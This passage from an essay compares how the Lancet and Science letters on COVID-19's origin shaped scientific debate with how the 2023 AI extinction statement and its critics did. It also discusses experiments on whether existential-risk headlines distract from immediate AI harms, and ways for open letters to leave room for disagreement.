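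Some scientists did describe fear, but they mostly attributed it to politics. Donald Trump, then president, was blaming China for the virus, and Chan told NBC News that people had found it "scarier to be associated with Trump and to become a tool for racists", according to The Washington Times. Relman gave a similar explanation. Jamie Metzl of the Atlantic Council, an international affairs think tank, said that voicing suspicions about a laboratory could have been career suicide, according to MJA InSight+ (2021). Chan, a postdoctoral researcher, thought the risk was greatest for established scientists, but Relman, an established professor, said he was not sure he would have spoken up at 40 or 45, when he was just getting started.

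Van Helden, Butler and colleagues (2021) wrote in *An appeal for an objective, open, and transparent scientific debate* that the Lancet letter itself had a "silencing effect" on the scientific debate, including among science journalists. These 16 scientists thought a laboratory accident plausible, so they had an interest in this explanation. They also mentioned several peer-reviewed papers since July 2020 on a possible research origin, so the silence was never complete. The Lancet letter came so early in the pandemic that there is hardly any earlier debate to compare with what followed.

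Both explanations can be partly right. A scientist who feared being associated with Trump might have kept quiet even without the Lancet letter. But once it was published, a colleague could call her idea a conspiracy theory and point to the 27 experts who signed it, much as a worried AI researcher could later point to Hinton.

### What changed in 2021

*Elite journals under scrutiny over role in Wuhan lab leak debate* (Times Higher Education, 7 June 2021) noted that only a month earlier much of the press had derided the laboratory theory and Facebook had banned it as misinformation. By late June, news organisations were correcting old articles and President Biden had ordered a new inquiry by his intelligence agencies, according to MIT Technology Review (2021). Relman cared most about Democratic politicians, who had largely shunned the idea. At a congressional hearing in July, the other three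 witnesses spoke only about natural origins, but he estimated that 95 per cent of the questions, from both parties, went to him.

Relman had made much the same argument alone in November 2020, in another leading journal, and it had attracted far less attention. The Science letter had 18 names on it, so the difference looks like an effect of numbers. Relman himself also credited the journal and the timing, and a good deal had happened in those six months:

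- Trump had left office, so there was less danger of seeming to support him.
- A joint study by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China had called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", although, as Bloom and colleagues complained, only 4 of its 313 pages dealt with the possibility.
- The WHO's own director-general had said that the study did not examine this possibility well enough, and the United States and 13 other countries had asked for greater clarity.
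- Investigators had tested more than 80,000 samples from Chinese wildlife sites and farms without finding the virus's source.

These events could have led scientists to speak up regardless of what their colleagues did, so the letter's effect is as hard to isolate as the extinction statement's.

In July 2021, 24 of the 27 signers of the Lancet letter published a second letter in the journal, *Science, not speculation, is essential to determine how SARS-CoV-2 reached humans* (Calisher, Carroll and colleagues, 2021). They now described a natural origin as their "working view", condemned nobody and welcomed calls for a rigorous investigation. The columnist Birrell, in *Why won’t The Lancet admit it was wrong?*, reports that Peter Palese, one of the three who did not sign again, said "a lot of disturbing information" had surfaced since the first letter. Since nearly all the signers accepted the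 milder text, the organisers might have lost few names by leaving out the condemnation in 2020, although some signers may have become less certain by the time of the second letter.

By then, people who defended a natural origin had reason to be nervous as well. On 4 June, Stanley Perlman, a virologist who had signed the first Lancet letter, received an email that called him "Dr. Frankenstein", according to CISAC's *Scientists battle over the ultimate origin story*. A caller told Relman that his "rabble-rousing" had led to death threats against a scientist who had dismissed the laboratory theory. Scientific American's *Divisive COVID ‘Lab Leak’ Debate Prompts Dire Warnings from Researchers* reports that some aggressive supporters of that theory had taken the Science letter as an endorsement. Perlman received his email three weeks after the Science letter, during heavy news coverage, so the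 two may be unrelated.

Michael Worobey, who signed the Science letter, later led a 2022 study that identified a Wuhan seafood market as the early centre of the pandemic. In January 2025, however, the CIA judged a laboratory leak more likely, according to CBS News' *Scientist who pushed for COVID lab leak theory investigation says high-risk research*. The Lancet signers may still be right about the virus's origin, but if their letter discouraged colleagues from investigating it, they made the origin harder to establish.

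### Three charges against the AI statements

The signers of the extinction statement condemned nobody, and a researcher who thought the danger wasn't real could decline to sign without being called a conspiracy theorist. The statement's critics were more worried that talk of extinction would draw attention away from other subjects.

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had made this argument about the pause letter in March 2023. With two co-authors, they wrote that its signers were dwelling on hypothetical dangers and ignoring harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and flooding the internet with synthetic media. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told the Guardian in June 2023 that the people issuing such warnings could pause AI if they wanted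 to.

The editors of *Nature* combined the charges the same month in an editorial, which the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) examines in detail in *Big bang, low bar*. They called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to "a magician's sleight of hand". They also thought that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

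The charge that the extinction statement publicised speculation is partly fair, because the statement gave readers names instead of an argument. But the fear was not fringe among researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent. Some speculation is also unavoidable when a disaster has never happened. Price points out that engineers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities, and that the decision still has to be made even if they refuse to estimate.

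The charge that the statement was marketing fits some signers much better than others. A chief executive who warns that his product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is, but Hinton had just quit his job at Google. There is little sign that the statement weakened the case for regulation. Von der Leyen used it to argue for a global panel on AI, though Sunak quoted it while keeping his light-touch approach.

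Price thinks people deciding how to respond to a risk should ignore attacks on the motives of those who warn of it, unless the attacks bear on whether their advice is credible. Attacks on the motives of those who signed the extinction statement do bear on this, because the signers were asking readers to trust their judgement. Nature's editors also attacked motives, and their opinion matters to almost every scientist who wants to publish. A young researcher who read "fearmongering" in their editorial could have decided to keep her worry to herself.

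### Does one worry crowd out another?

A House of Lords committee also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article adds that present harms such as disinformation would weigh more heavily in the global South.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not differ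 between topics. All participants then rated various dangers.

The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential threats differed from those of the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 (uncertain) |
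| Impact of immediate harms, if they occur (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (uncertain) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (uncertain) | +0.07 (uncertain) |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, we would expect three or four of these to pass the usual significance test by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

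This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people care less about biased software or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. Someone answering a survey can rate both dangers highly, but a minister with time for one bill, an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. The participants also answered after a single reading, while the critics were complaining about months of coverage. Counting parliamentary debates, news stories and research grants on each subject before and after May 2023 would come closer to testing the critics' claim, though ChatGPT's popularity was also increasing interest in both subjects.

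### Do doubters feel pressure to hide their view?

The best-known sceptics, including LeCun, Gebru, Bender and Whittaker, attacked such warnings under their own names, and the AI Impacts surveys suggest that many less famous researchers were also sceptical.

A sceptic on a team that exists to prevent a catastrophe is in a more difficult position. Her colleagues may see her doubts as careless, and her salary may depend on other people believing in the danger. Grace observed that groups reward members for voicing the group's fears, which would apply directly to her. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but he wrote this as a signer of the employees' letter, which is safer than refusing to sign and explaining why.

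Price's argument could add to the pressure on her. He says that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a disaster that costs 1,000, it is worth taking when the chance of the disaster is above 0.1 per cent. Price infers that people who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden of proof, and that others should be sceptical of experts who are "overly dismissive".

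This is a sound rule for choosing precautions, but people still need honest estimates to apply it. If five experts put the chance at 10 per cent and five at 0.01 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent. If the five doubters keep quiet, the average appears to be 10 per cent. The precaution is worthwhile in both cases, so Price's rule leads to the same choice. But a government deciding how much to spend would think the danger twice as large as its experts on average believe.

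Public examples cannot show how many people hide their doubts, because people who hide them well do not appear among the examples. A list experiment, which asks people how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones, would be more informative. Researchers could survey safety teams and university departments, adding the statement "The risk of extinction from AI is too small to worry about" to the list for a random half of each group and asking the other half about it directly. If agreement was much higher in the indirect answers than in the direct ones, but only on safety teams, that would suggest that people there now feel pressure to hide doubts about the risk rather than concern about it.

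### If the disaster does not come

Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that the warnings of 2023 would look silly if some quiet years followed. This can happen even to experts who judge the risk perfectly. If they warn about ten independent dangers, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening, there is a 60 per cent chance that none will happen. Many people would then conclude that the experts raise false alarms. Similarly, if an expert correctly puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that she would seem to have been wrong.

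Price accepts some false alarms because missing a real disaster would be worse. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that it was too cold to launch, and a NASA official had replied that he was "appalled" by their recommendation. Needlessly delaying a launch would have done far less harm than the accident did. Price acknowledges the objection that someone could block almost anything by inventing a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that decision-makers have to consider the expertise of whoever is warning them.

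He also quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, where staff treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients to miss as few real cases as possible. Because everyone knows about this policy, a patient who turns out to be well does not think the doctor was lying, and the hospital loses little trust. The extinction statement included no probability, so the public could not know how often to expect such a warning not to come true.

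A warning that seems not to have come true can also bring back the silence it broke. A researcher who still thinks the danger is real after ten uneventful years would have to defend her view and explain the earlier alarm. Experts can also lose trust by dismissing a danger. Chan believes that scientists' refusal to consider a laboratory accident helped turn people against them and made it easier to cut research funding, though she took part in the dispute and the cuts had other causes.

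### Leaving room to disagree

Organisers can reduce the risk of silencing people by asking for an inquiry instead of condemning a view. A scientist who was fairly sure that the COVID-19 virus came from a market could still sign the Science letter. Worobey signed it and did not have to take anything back when he published his evidence for a market origin.

This works less well for a statement meant to reveal a worry. If the Center for AI Safety had asked only for research into whether AI could cause extinction, many doubters would have signed, and the list would not have shown who was afraid. The Science organisers did not have this problem because they thought many colleagues privately believed that nobody knew the answer. Organisers who want to reveal a fear can still name it without insulting people who do not share it.

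Disclosing interests also makes it easier to disagree, because readers can see which signatures to discount. The Lancet signers' second letter included a long statement of interests. It disclosed that John Mackenzie had advised a centre at the Wuhan institute until 2011 and that Jonna Mazet was still collaborating there. Daszak's entry described his organisation's work in China at length but still did not name the institute. The extinction statement gave signers' job titles, which showed who ran an AI company but not who owned shares in one or whose research depended on a donor worried about extinction.

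Organisers could also report how many people declined. If 27 scientists sign, the list is good evidence of agreement among those asked if the organisers approached 30, but evidence of disagreement, or at least widespread reluctance, if they approached 270. Relman said of the Science letter that there were "almost no noes", and Bloom said in Fred Hutch's *Understanding the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021) that most of the scientists they contacted had agreed to sign. But they said this in interviews, not in the letter, and they had chosen whom to ask. The count would be better evidence if organisers invited everyone on someone else's list, such as all the authors at a conference.

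They should also ask people why they declined. Two well-known scientists hesitated over the Science letter because they feared it would feed racism against Asians, not because they disagreed with its content. Counting refusals alone would have put them among its opponents.
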